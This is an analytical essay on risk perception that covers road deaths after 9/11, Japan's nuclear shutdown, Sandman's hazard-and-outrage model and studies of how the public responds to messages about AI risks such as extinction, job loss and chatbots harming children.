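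To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He raised this baseline by nine crashes a month because the months before the attacks had exceeded the average by that much. The surplus was 317 crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine, or 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this amounts to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counts on the hijacked planes. The surplus averages 125 crashes a month, slightly more than the largest deviation he typically found for a given month in the previous five years, which was about 115. One such month would be weak evidence of a real increase, but all twelve were above the baseline. Gigerenzer stresses that the figure is only an estimate, since a study of this kind can't rule out every other cause.

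The estimated number of extra deaths depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Gigerenzer had initially estimated 353 for the last three months of 2001. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, projected the trend from earlier in 2001 and got 1,018 for the same three months. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths. But its test for miles driven used only nine data points and would probably have missed a real increase.

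Sivak and Flannagan's larger number gives little support to Gigerenzer's explanation, because most of their extra deaths weren't on the roads people would use for long trips. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. Travel on rural interstates was 4% higher than expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. Some people who gave up a flight may have taken a family trip by car nearer home, but few of those who died seem to have been driving a long route, such as New York to Chicago, instead of flying.

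Differences between states give some support to the idea that people switched from flying to driving. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by an average of 27 miles per inhabitant over the year before, compared with a usual rise of about 10. It rose more in states closer to New York, where people had shown more signs of stress, and in states with more major highway per inhabitant. The link with highways was the stronger of the two, and only rural highways mattered, as one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. Traffic deaths also rose more in states where driving rose more. But distance from New York is a crude measure of fear, and together with highway length it explained only about a third of the variation in driving.

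Frightened people may also drive worse. Deaths per mile rose by 4.2% nationally and 10.7% in the Northeast, where *Driving under the influence (of stress)* found that more fatal accidents involved a citation for alcohol or drugs. *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel* (Stecklov and Goldstein, 2004) found that fatal accidents jumped by 35% three days after a terrorist attack. Few of those drivers would have been replacing a flight. If stress caused some of the American deaths, fear contributed to them, but the victims hadn't necessarily misjudged the risk of flying.

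Others may have avoided airports because of the queues. A team at Cornell University estimated that the switch to driving had killed 1,200 people, a figure it later raised to as many as 2,300. One of its members, Daniel Simon, told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005) that the data "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security. The team then measured the effect of the hassle separately in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007), using the fact that American airports began screening checked bags at different times. When an airport started screening, the number of passengers beginning a journey there fell by about 6%, while the number of passengers changing planes there, who didn't have to go through screening, stayed the same.

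Blalock and colleagues calculate that the inconvenience of bag screening led to 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. They multiply 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip, and then by 15 road deaths per million lost boardings. The death rate comes from their own study of driving after the attacks, so the result is no more certain than that study. Most airports began screening bags too late to explain the deaths Gigerenzer counted, because his count ended in September 2002. Other new rules, such as arriving up to two hours early, took effect earlier and could account for some of those deaths.

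Fear of one kind of transport doesn't always lead people to a more dangerous one. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes both fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Londoners avoided the Underground after the bombings of July 2005, and many apparently cycled instead. In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton found 214 more cyclist casualties than expected over six months, a rise of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents. The harm a fear does therefore depends a great deal on the alternatives people have.

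### Japan after Fukushima

Unlike the Americans who drove to avoid flying, most of the people who died because Japan shut down its nuclear reactors had not made the decision that put them at risk. An earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, which cost more. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated how many people died because they cut back on heating.

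Neidell and colleagues relied on regional differences in how much the shutdown raised electricity prices. These arose because nuclear power had supplied 44% of electricity in some regions before the accident and none in others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 14% in Okinawa. Changes in household demand are unlikely to have caused these increases, because the government regulated prices, which jumped when it approved a company's request to raise them. The study found that households used less electricity within a month or two of a price rise, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes depend on electricity for heating.

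They then looked at monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Very cold months are deadlier than mild ones everywhere, but if expensive heating kills people, the gap should widen as prices rise. It did, and the researchers calculate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. This design is stronger than a comparison of road deaths before and after a single event, because prices rose at different times and by different amounts. The national figure is less certain, since it is only right if people in small towns and villages responded as city dwellers did. World oil prices also contributed to the price rises, particularly in 2012.

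The researchers compare this toll with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. The abstract of their 2019 draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, suggested that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published version makes this comparison in its text but not in its abstract. The comparison depends on whether the accident's toll includes deaths from the evacuation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them to the strain of evacuation. World Nuclear News reported in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* that the shutdown had killed more people than the evacuation. That is plausible for the national estimate but not for the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities.

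A fair assessment must also count the accidents the shutdown might have prevented. If another accident would have killed 130 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent about 35 of them in four years to offset 4,500 deaths. If the evacuation would have killed another 2,000 people, preventing about two accidents would have been enough. Even two more meltdowns in four years seems very unlikely, so closing every reactor for so long probably caused more deaths than it prevented. A shorter closure is easier to defend, because a tsunami had just overwhelmed a plant that was supposed to be safe, and engineers needed time to check whether the others had the same weakness. The government could also have kept the reactors closed and helped poor households with their winter bills.

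### Love Canal, Alar and anthrax

Sunstein argues that the public's neglect of probability leads governments to spend too much on remote risks. His examples include Love Canal, Alar and the anthrax letters of 2001. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, chemicals from an old dump seeped into basements. The state declared a health emergency in 1978 and hundreds of families eventually left, but later research found no clear overall increase in cancer among former residents. In 1989 a television report linked Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, to cancer in children. Apple sales collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food, although the risk to any one child was small. The anthrax letters killed five people but made millions nervous about opening their post.

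These fears look more reasonable in light of what people knew at the time. Love Canal residents could not tell how much they had been exposed to, and the state health commissioner advised pregnant women and small children to leave. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already classed Alar as a probable human carcinogen, and parents could avoid it by buying oranges instead of apples, although apple growers lost a lot of money as a result. During the anthrax attacks, officials at first thought that sealed letters posed little danger to postal workers, but then two postal workers died, and nobody knew how many more letters were on the way. At least for the first few weeks, the anthrax attacks resembled the exception Sunstein allows for risks whose probability nobody can state.

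Three Mile Island is a stronger example of overreaction. A presidential commission concluded that the 1979 accident at this Pennsylvania nuclear plant would probably cause less than one case of cancer. Sunstein and Zeckhauser say that the public reaction nonetheless stopped the United States from building new nuclear plants for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built in their place surely did more damage to health. They overstate the accident's effect, because utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 and went on to finish many that were under construction. But even a small part of the air pollution from those coal and oil plants could easily have done more harm than the leak.

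Three Mile Island is a doubtful example of probability neglect, though. Sunstein and Zeckhauser list four reasons why people overreact to environmental risks. People resent risks that others impose on them, and those who demand protection often don't pay for it. They may think a risk is larger than it is. Scientists may build so much caution into their estimates that the final figure is far too high. Or people may have an accurate figure but be too upset to use it. Only the last is probability neglect, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser put Three Mile Island under the second, overestimating the risk. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had come out the same month, and they think it made an accident seem more likely.

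The American limit on arsenic in drinking water shows how hard it is to judge whether a policy is an overreaction. The Clinton administration proposed cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, the Bush administration suspended the change, and a public outcry brought it back. By one estimate, the stricter limit would cost a household 86 cents a year in the largest water districts and $163 in the smallest. Fear of arsenic could therefore have led to a rule that was a bargain in a big city but very expensive in a village. Sunstein and Zeckhauser conclude that the limit should vary with the size of the district, but don't say what it should be.

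They also point out that a precaution can be worth paying for because it calms people. Mounted police may catch fewer criminals than officers in cars, but residents who hear the horses at night feel safer. Airport screening might be valuable for the same reason, even if it misses many weapons. The loss of passengers that Blalock and colleagues found suggests that the inconvenience of bag screening mattered more to travellers than any reassurance it gave.

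### Neglect, distrust or missing information

We can't tell from traffic statistics why an American drove 500 miles in November 2001 instead of flying. She might have known that another hijacking was very unlikely but been too frightened for that to affect her choice, which would be probability neglect. She might have thought another hijacking quite likely because she didn't believe the government's assurances. She might not have known how dangerous driving is. Gigerenzer notes that few people know that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. Or she might have wanted to avoid the queues at the airport.

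Garrick Blalock, Simon's co-author, told The Cornell Daily Sun that people give too much weight to severe but improbable outcomes. He may be right, but their study didn't measure how likely travellers thought another attack was. Gigerenzer recommends telling the public how the risks of driving and flying compare, though he concedes that facts won't change everyone's behaviour. The comparison would help travellers who don't know the figures, but it might not help someone who knows them and is still terrified.

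In Japan, distrust is at least as plausible an explanation as probability neglect. Before 2011, power companies and regulators had assured the public that the country's reactors were safe. Someone who wanted them to stay closed after the meltdown may have cared a great deal about the probability of another accident but not believed the people stating it.

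## The hazard and outrage model

Japanese people who distrusted power companies after Fukushima were reacting to something that accident statistics leave out. Peter Sandman, a communication researcher at Rutgers University who later became a full-time consultant, made such reactions half of his definition of risk. His formula is Risk = Hazard + Outrage, where hazard is the technical danger and outrage is everything else about a situation that upsets people. The formula works well as a checklist for anyone facing an angry public meeting. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that outrage matters more than danger, and Sandman's most quoted number has no clear source.

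### Where the formula came from

In 1985 Sandman began giving a speech called "Apathy Versus Hysteria", about the risks people underestimate and those they overestimate. Sandman (1993) recalls in *Responding to Community Outrage* that he soon noticed companies and agencies cared more about a slightly different contrast, between the risks that worry experts and the risks that worry the public. By 1987 he had renamed the speech "Hazard Versus Outrage". He uses "hazard" to mean expected harm and "outrage" to mean everything people worry about that experts ignore.

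Sandman describes himself as a populariser of other people's research. *Explaining Environmental Risk* (Sandman, 1986), a booklet for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), credits the psychometric researchers Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and lists dread among many features. The 1993 book discusses twelve components that Sandman thinks dominate most controversies and briefly adds eight more. *Risk communication* (Covello and Sandman, 2001) also lists twenty, though not quite the same ones. The table gives the main twelve, mostly with examples from these writings.

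| Less outrage | More outrage | Example of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Coerced | Going skiing, or being pushed down the mountain |
| Natural | Industrial | Radon from rock, or from factory waste |
| Familiar | Exotic | Peanut butter, or a high-tech waste plant |
| Not memorable | Memorable | An obscure leak, or the Bhopal disaster |
| Not dreaded | Dreaded | Emphysema, or cancer |
| Chronic | Catastrophic | Scattered deaths, or a whole neighbourhood at once |
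| Knowable | Unknowable | Slipping on ice, or years of low doses of a chemical |
| Controlled by oneself | Controlled by others | Driving, or sitting in the passenger seat |
| Fair | Unfair | A shared risk, or one that a single town bears for others |
| Morally irrelevant | Morally relevant | A drug's side effects, or pollution forced on a poor town |
| Trustworthy source | Untrustworthy source | A regulator with a good record, or a firm with a bad one |
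| Responsive process | Unresponsive process | Asking residents first, or telling them afterwards |

The last two rows are the most important departure from the psychometric research. They describe the organisation in charge, so a survey that asks people to rate a list of hazards can't easily measure them.

New Jersey's experience with radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, shows how the components work. According to official estimates that Sandman cites, about 30% of homes in the north of the state had enough natural radon to pose a lifetime cancer risk of more than 1 in 100, yet only 5% of homeowners there had arranged to test for it. In three towns the radon came from industrial waste in landfill. Radon levels there were no higher than in many homes with natural radon, but residents successfully demanded a clean-up costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per home. The difference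 may not be entirely due to outrage, since residents could make someone else pay for the landfill, while homeowners with natural radon would probably have had to pay for repairs themselves.

The plus sign in "Risk = Hazard + Outrage" can't be taken literally. The gas tank in the imaginary town has a hazard of 0.1 expected deaths a year, and outrage has no unit that could be added to that. Sandman admits that the plus sign bothers technical people and offers them R = f(H,O) instead, meaning that risk is some function of hazard and outrage. Since he doesn't specify the function, the formula can't be used to predict how much a given increase in outrage should matter. Outrage also has so many components, none of them weighted, that it is easy to find one that explains any public reaction after the fact.

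Covello and Sandman consider taking the formula literally, which would mean that making a risk fairer makes it smaller. That is true only if "risk" means something like how objectionable a danger is. The town's residents would have less to complain about if the fertiliser company compensated them and gave them a say in safety, but the tank would be just as likely to leak unless they used that say to make the tank safer.

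### The correlation of 0.2

Sandman's main evidence that danger and upset are separate is the weak correlation between them. In the 1993 book he writes that if you ranked a long list of hazards by annual deaths, and then by how much they upset people, the two rankings would correlate at about 0.2. He squares this to conclude that one ranking accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. Sandman (1994), in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, extends the figure to illness and damage to ecosystems.

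Neither work gives a source for the number, and the book has no footnotes. Soon after giving the number, the book describes *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 EPA report that compared risks by their effects on health, ecosystems and society and by public concern. The book says the correlations among these were very low, but it doesn't give 0.2 for any of them. By 2001, Covello and Sandman were writing of "virtually no correlation", without a figure. It is best to treat the number as a consultant's rough summary.

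A low correlation is plausible, but its size would depend on which hazards were on the list, as in the psychometric studies. A low correlation also wouldn't show that outrage upsets people. Sandman concedes that he uses "outrage" both for the circumstances that provoke people, such as secrecy, and for their reaction. If the word means their reaction, the claim that outrage upsets people is true only by definition. To show that secrecy or unfairness makes a danger seem greater, researchers have to vary those conditions while keeping the danger the same.

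### Four tasks for a communicator

On his website, Sandman sorts risk communication into four tasks, depending on how high the hazard and the outrage are.

When a hazard is high but people aren't upset, the communicator tries to alarm them enough that they act, for example by testing their homes for radon. Sandman calls this precaution advocacy. He thinks it is harder than it sounds, because most people are apathetic about most risks. In a 1987 *EPA Journal* article, he advised making serious hazards more outrageous and gave campaigns against drunk driving and second-hand smoke as models. Both hazards suit this approach because they harm people who didn't choose the risk.

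Outrage management is for the reverse case, in which people are furious or frightened about a small hazard. Sandman recommends apologising for mistakes, giving critics credit for improvements and acknowledging grievances, rather than telling people to calm down, which doesn't work. His book describes a company that wants to build a chemical factory. The company could simply announce that it owns the land, or it could pay for residents to hire their own expert, negotiate compensation and penalties with them, and guarantee in writing that it won't build without their agreement. He is certain that residents will consider the factory less risky in the second case, though they may still turn it down.

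When hazard and outrage are both high, the task is crisis communication. People have good reason to be upset, so the communicator helps them cope and guides them through the danger. An infectious disease can call for all three approaches at different times. Communicators may first need to warn people who ignore it, later calm those who overreact to a few cases, and then lead the public through a serious epidemic.

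The fourth task, consultation, is for moderate hazards and moderate outrage. Sandman calls this the "sweet spot" and says he rarely writes about it because it is easy. But his 1986 booklet advises agencies to start consulting the public before they have settled on an answer, and to present their options tentatively so that residents can add some and rule out others. Once a 300-page report is finished, it is too late to ask for comments.

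### Three experiments with news stories

*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) is the best direct test of the model. In three experiments, New Jersey residents read invented newspaper stories about a chemical hazard. Some read about a government agency that was open and helpful, others about one that was secretive or dismissive. In the second and third experiments, the stories also described the neighbours as either calm or angry.

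| Experiment and measure | People | Responsive agency | Unresponsive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaking barrels: seriousness (1–6) | 86 | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| 1. Planned incinerator: seriousness (1–6) | 86 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| 2. Leaking barrels: seriousness (1–6) | 156 | 2.65 | 4.96 |
| 3. Chemical spill: perceived risk (3–18) | 499 | 13.42 | 14.18 |

In the first experiment, neither difference in seriousness was statistically significant, but the unresponsive agency in the barrels story did make people angrier. The share who said they would feel angry doubled, from 42.5% to 84.8%. The share who said they would feel frightened rose from 37.5% to 52.2%, which could be chance. For the second experiment, the researchers made the two versions differ much more and stopped people from looking back at the story as they answered. These changes produced a very large effect, but the researchers call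 the agency's behaviour in that story "arguably unrealistic".

The third experiment, the largest and most careful, measured perceived risk by adding up ratings of how serious, important and worrying a spill of the solvent perchloroethylene was. The unresponsive agency raised the total by 0.76 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. It made no reliable difference to whether people would spend $500 to have their water tested (3.16 against 3.36 on a 6-point scale).

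The researchers also varied how dangerous the spill was and how much technical detail the story contained. Extra detail had no effect on any answer, but readers didn't notice there was more, so this is weak evidence about what a clear explanation could achieve. One group read about a spill roughly 100,000 times worse than the others'. They rated it slightly more serious, by less than a third of a standard deviation, but the greater danger didn't reliably change their worry or the total score.

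Sandman (1995), in *Hazard Versus Outrage*, summarises this as showing that outrage affected perceived seriousness more than a 100,000-fold difference in danger did. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The effect of outrage was small, and the test of danger compared only about 220 people, fewer than half as many as the test of outrage. Part of the 100,000-fold difference came from the number of people exposed, which needn't affect how worried one resident should be. Each person read about only one spill, so they had nothing to compare its figures with. Still, such an enormous difference had strikingly little effect, which fits the evidence that people respond weakly to the size of a harm.

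A more basic problem is that the two versions didn't describe equally safe situations. In the second experiment, the helpful official handed out a list of every chemical in the barrels, while in the other story the exact contents were still unknown. In the third, the helpful agency planned to test local wells and the other refused. A reader could reasonably infer from these details that the unhelpful agency's spill was more dangerous, without feeling any outrage. Sandman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that readers may have been less inclined to believe a secretive official's reassurances, and they suggest repeating the study with information from a neutral source.

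The experiments also don't test whether outrage simply adds to hazard, as the model's plus sign implies. If it did, bad behaviour by an agency would raise perceived risk by the same amount for a grave spill as for a trivial one. Nobody in the third experiment read about a grave spill and an unresponsive agency together, so the results can't show whether the increase is the same.

### Objections to the model

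One objection is that "outrage" lumps moral judgments together with emotions. Sandman likes the word because it suggests a strong but justified emotion, though he grants that it may encourage managers to dismiss the public as emotional. Elsewhere he rejects equating hazard with facts and outrage with feelings, because outrage is as real and measurable as hazard. This is a fair answer to a manager who wants to ignore angry residents, but it doesn't separate the judgment from the emotion. Suppose the fertiliser company had hidden the tank from the town for years. The residents' anger at the secrecy would be justified whatever the chance of a leak, but their fear might still be far too strong, unless the secrecy gave them reason to think the tank was less safe than the company claimed.

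The four tasks blur this difference. Sandman describes people facing a small hazard as "excessively upset" and people facing a large one as "appropriately upset", which makes hazard alone the standard for both anger and fear. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that outrage is a legitimate part of risk. He does explain why people confuse the two emotions. Law and custom treat danger as the only respectable reason to oppose an incinerator, so someone who objects to being lied to has to argue that the incinerator threatens their family's health, and eventually comes to believe it. NWCPHP's *Risk Perception*, a training guide for public health workers, simplifies the model further by changing the formula to "Hazard + Outrage = Perceived Risk", although Sandman's book rejects the idea that experts see the real risk and the public merely perceives it.

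Critics also suspect that the model serves whoever hires the consultant. SourceWatch's *Peter Sandman*, a wiki entry, says that he has advised "tarnished companies" on easing the constraints that communities put on their business, but also that he works for non-profit groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund. The 1993 book explicitly addresses officials who face a small hazard and an outraged public. In 1987, Sandman himself complained that some managers wanted help with serious hazards, hoping that clever communication could replace making them safer.

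Sandman's main defence is that an organisation has to fix the causes of outrage. In *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (1991), he says that companies and agencies usually can't reduce outrage much until they change themselves. If they treat people unfairly or dishonestly, he argues, communication will do little to stop the protests, and most of us wouldn't want it to. This is a good answer where the remedy gives residents real power, such as a written right to refuse the factory. It is weaker where the remedy is an apology or a more courteous spokesman. A company can be courteous about a dangerous plant, and residents would be worse off if that courtesy led them to stop asking questions.

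The model therefore depends on an outside judgment of whether the hazard really is small. Sandman says that he has no expertise in assessing risks and that honest people often disagree about whether the public needs warning or calming. He thinks experts are usually right about hazard, but he is scathing about how they arrive at their figures. He writes that they estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by multiplying the estimated frequencies of other events that have never happened. In *Website Columns by Peter M. Sandman*, he later advises being sceptical both of claims that experts agree and of claims that they disagree.

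Such scepticism is sensible, but it doesn't help a communicator decide what to do. Covello and Sandman note that an assessment may show only that a risk is "somewhere between serious and nonexistent". When people are frightened and the estimate is that wide, one adviser could recommend outrage management and another crisis communication, and both would be following the model correctly.

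## What AI risk messages arouse

Sandman's model is hard to apply to the dangers of AI, because experts disagree so much about the hazard that the model can support either warning people or calming them. It also seems to predict outrage poorly. Human extinction has more of the features that Sandman says upset people than job loss or deepfakes do, yet fewer people worry about it. Research on AI risk messages suggests that this is partly because people think extinction is unlikely. But none of the studies varied the probability stated in the message, which a test of probability neglect would require.

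### Five AI harms on Sandman's list

The table below scores five AI harms from 0 to 2 on nine of Sandman's twelve components, where 2 means that the harm clearly has the upsetting feature. The scores are rough judgments. The table leaves out three components that apply about equally to all five harms: AI is industrial rather than natural, the people in charge of it aren't widely trusted, and many people find the authorities unresponsive. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the March edition, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

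| Upsetting feature | Extinction | Cyberattack by AI agents | Job loss | Deepfakes | Chatbot harming a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exotic | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dreaded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknowable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Controlled by others | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unfair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
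| Morally relevant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

Extinction scores highest because nobody could opt out of it and it would kill everyone at once. It loses a point for memorability because people know it only from films, and another for fairness because the developers would die too. People are familiar with hacking but not with software agents that do it unprompted. Most victims would lose data or money, not their lives. Unemployment is an old danger that usually affects a few people at a time, though a sudden wave of layoffs would deserve a higher score for catastrophe. Unemployment is also unfair because the people who lose their jobs aren't the ones who profit. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who imagined driverless trucks running on his motorway day and night and said there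 was nothing he could do about it.

A fake sexual image obviously wrongs the person whose face it shows, but few people dread deepfakes as they dread death. Parents have some control over a child's use of chatbots, which lowers two of the scores for harm to children. But this harm has identifiable victims, such as Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots.

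Public concern doesn't follow these totals. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reports that 71% of Americans worried in 2025 that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Giving more weight to memorability and less to catastrophe would bring the totals closer to the polls, but a simpler explanation is that many people worry less about extinction because they think it is improbable.

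Experts also disagree about which hazards are large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose, from 24 AI risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8% of them, when picking at random would have given each risk 12.5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was that people rule catastrophe out as impossible, while another replied that the current approach to AI doesn't lead to general AI at all. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that many experts see AI as a threat to jobs, while others argue that it creates them.

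Two advisers who disagree about the risk of extinction could therefore both follow Sandman's model, one by warning the public and the other by calming it. The usual roles also don't fit the AI debate. Sandman typically advises companies facing an angry public over a small hazard, but the leaders of some AI companies are themselves calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposes one.

### Jobs and children against extinction

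*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, so the authors are not neutral academics.

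An October 2025 survey of 1,063 American adults tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

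This method ranks the messages against each other but doesn't test whether any of them works. Even if all 18 had persuaded people to write to their representatives, one theme would still have come last. Trippenbach and colleagues say they were looking for messages that would make people likely to act, but participants only judged how compelling the messages were. Nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone, and there was no control group. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the midpoint of the scale.

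People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message can therefore be compelling without moving people to political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on AI risk. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with what people say about jobs. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Messages about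 jobs may therefore appeal to many people who don't feel personally threatened.

The paper discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that it credits with changing public opinion. It explains the film's effect by pointing out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, a serious AI accident could make extinction messages more effective by giving people something to compare them with.

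The claim that extinction warnings have failed so far rests mainly on opinion polls and internet searches. The share of people who said they were concerned about losing control of AI stayed roughly steady at about 60%. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. No mass movement followed the extinction warnings, but this doesn't show that other messages would have started one. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the stories about suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still recommend using them.

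### Whether extinction stories distract people

Other critics worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

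The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. This mixes what AI could do with what it will do, and is not quite a measure of fear or of probability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question was unclear and added separate ones about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Their article reports regressions for the effect of extinction headlines on the judged likelihood of present harms, but not for the effect on the judged likelihood of extinction.

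The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be chance. Five headlines don't seem to make people care much less about present harms. Months of coverage might, and so might a change in what governments and funders pay attention to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave these institutional effects open. A related charge is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the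 success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk.

Participants thought extinction-type risks were much less likely than present harms but gave the two about the same rating for impact. It is odd to rate a catastrophe for humanity as no more significant than biased software. Participants may have been insensitive to scale, as in the charity experiments, or they may have put both near the top of a scale that couldn't register a harm thousands of times worse. In either case, their lower concern about extinction would have to come mostly from thinking it less likely, so people aren't neglecting probability altogether.

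That inference assumes that people judge the likelihood first and then worry accordingly. Under the affect heuristic, the feeling could come first, and someone who feels nothing about extinction would conclude that it is improbable. Hoes and Gilardi's data can't show which came first, because participants supplied their own probabilities.

### A lecture and a doomsday packet

People's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can change a lot after a single event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Before and after the event, 89 attendees estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The median rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who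 knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. No self-described expert raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it was already almost as high as it could be. The study didn't measure fear, so it can't show whether the audience became more afraid, or whether their fear rose with their estimates.

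*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a more controlled design. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of texts and answered again. Four packets each described one of two kinds of AI system in either human-like or neutral language. The researchers included a fifth, called Doomsday, to check that one reading session could produce a detectable change of view. It collected articles about severe, large-scale risks. Because the Doomsday packet differs from the others in subject as well as in how alarming it is, comparing them can't isolate what makes a warning effective.

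The three studies with reported results measured different outcomes.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Hoes and Gilardi | The Harvard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | No | Only general feelings about AI | No |
| Judged probability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy support | No | Yes | Only as a global priority |
| Action | No | Signing a petition | No |
| Varied the stated probability | No | No | No |

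Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, so it provides little evidence about feelings, policy or petitions. Even when a message changes several of these outcomes, the studies can't show whether it made people neglect probability or only raised their estimate of it.

Researchers could test whether vivid language makes fear less sensitive to probability by giving different people versions of the same AI warning. Each version would state the chance of catastrophe as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, in either plain or vivid language. The researchers would then ask how afraid each person was, what probability they believed, which policies they supported and whether they would sign a real petition. If fear rose with the stated probability in the plain version but hardly at all in the vivid one, that would be good evidence that vivid language has this effect. The researchers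 would have to attribute each number to a source that participants found credible, since many people would doubt any precise figure for an unprecedented event.

### The summer of 2026

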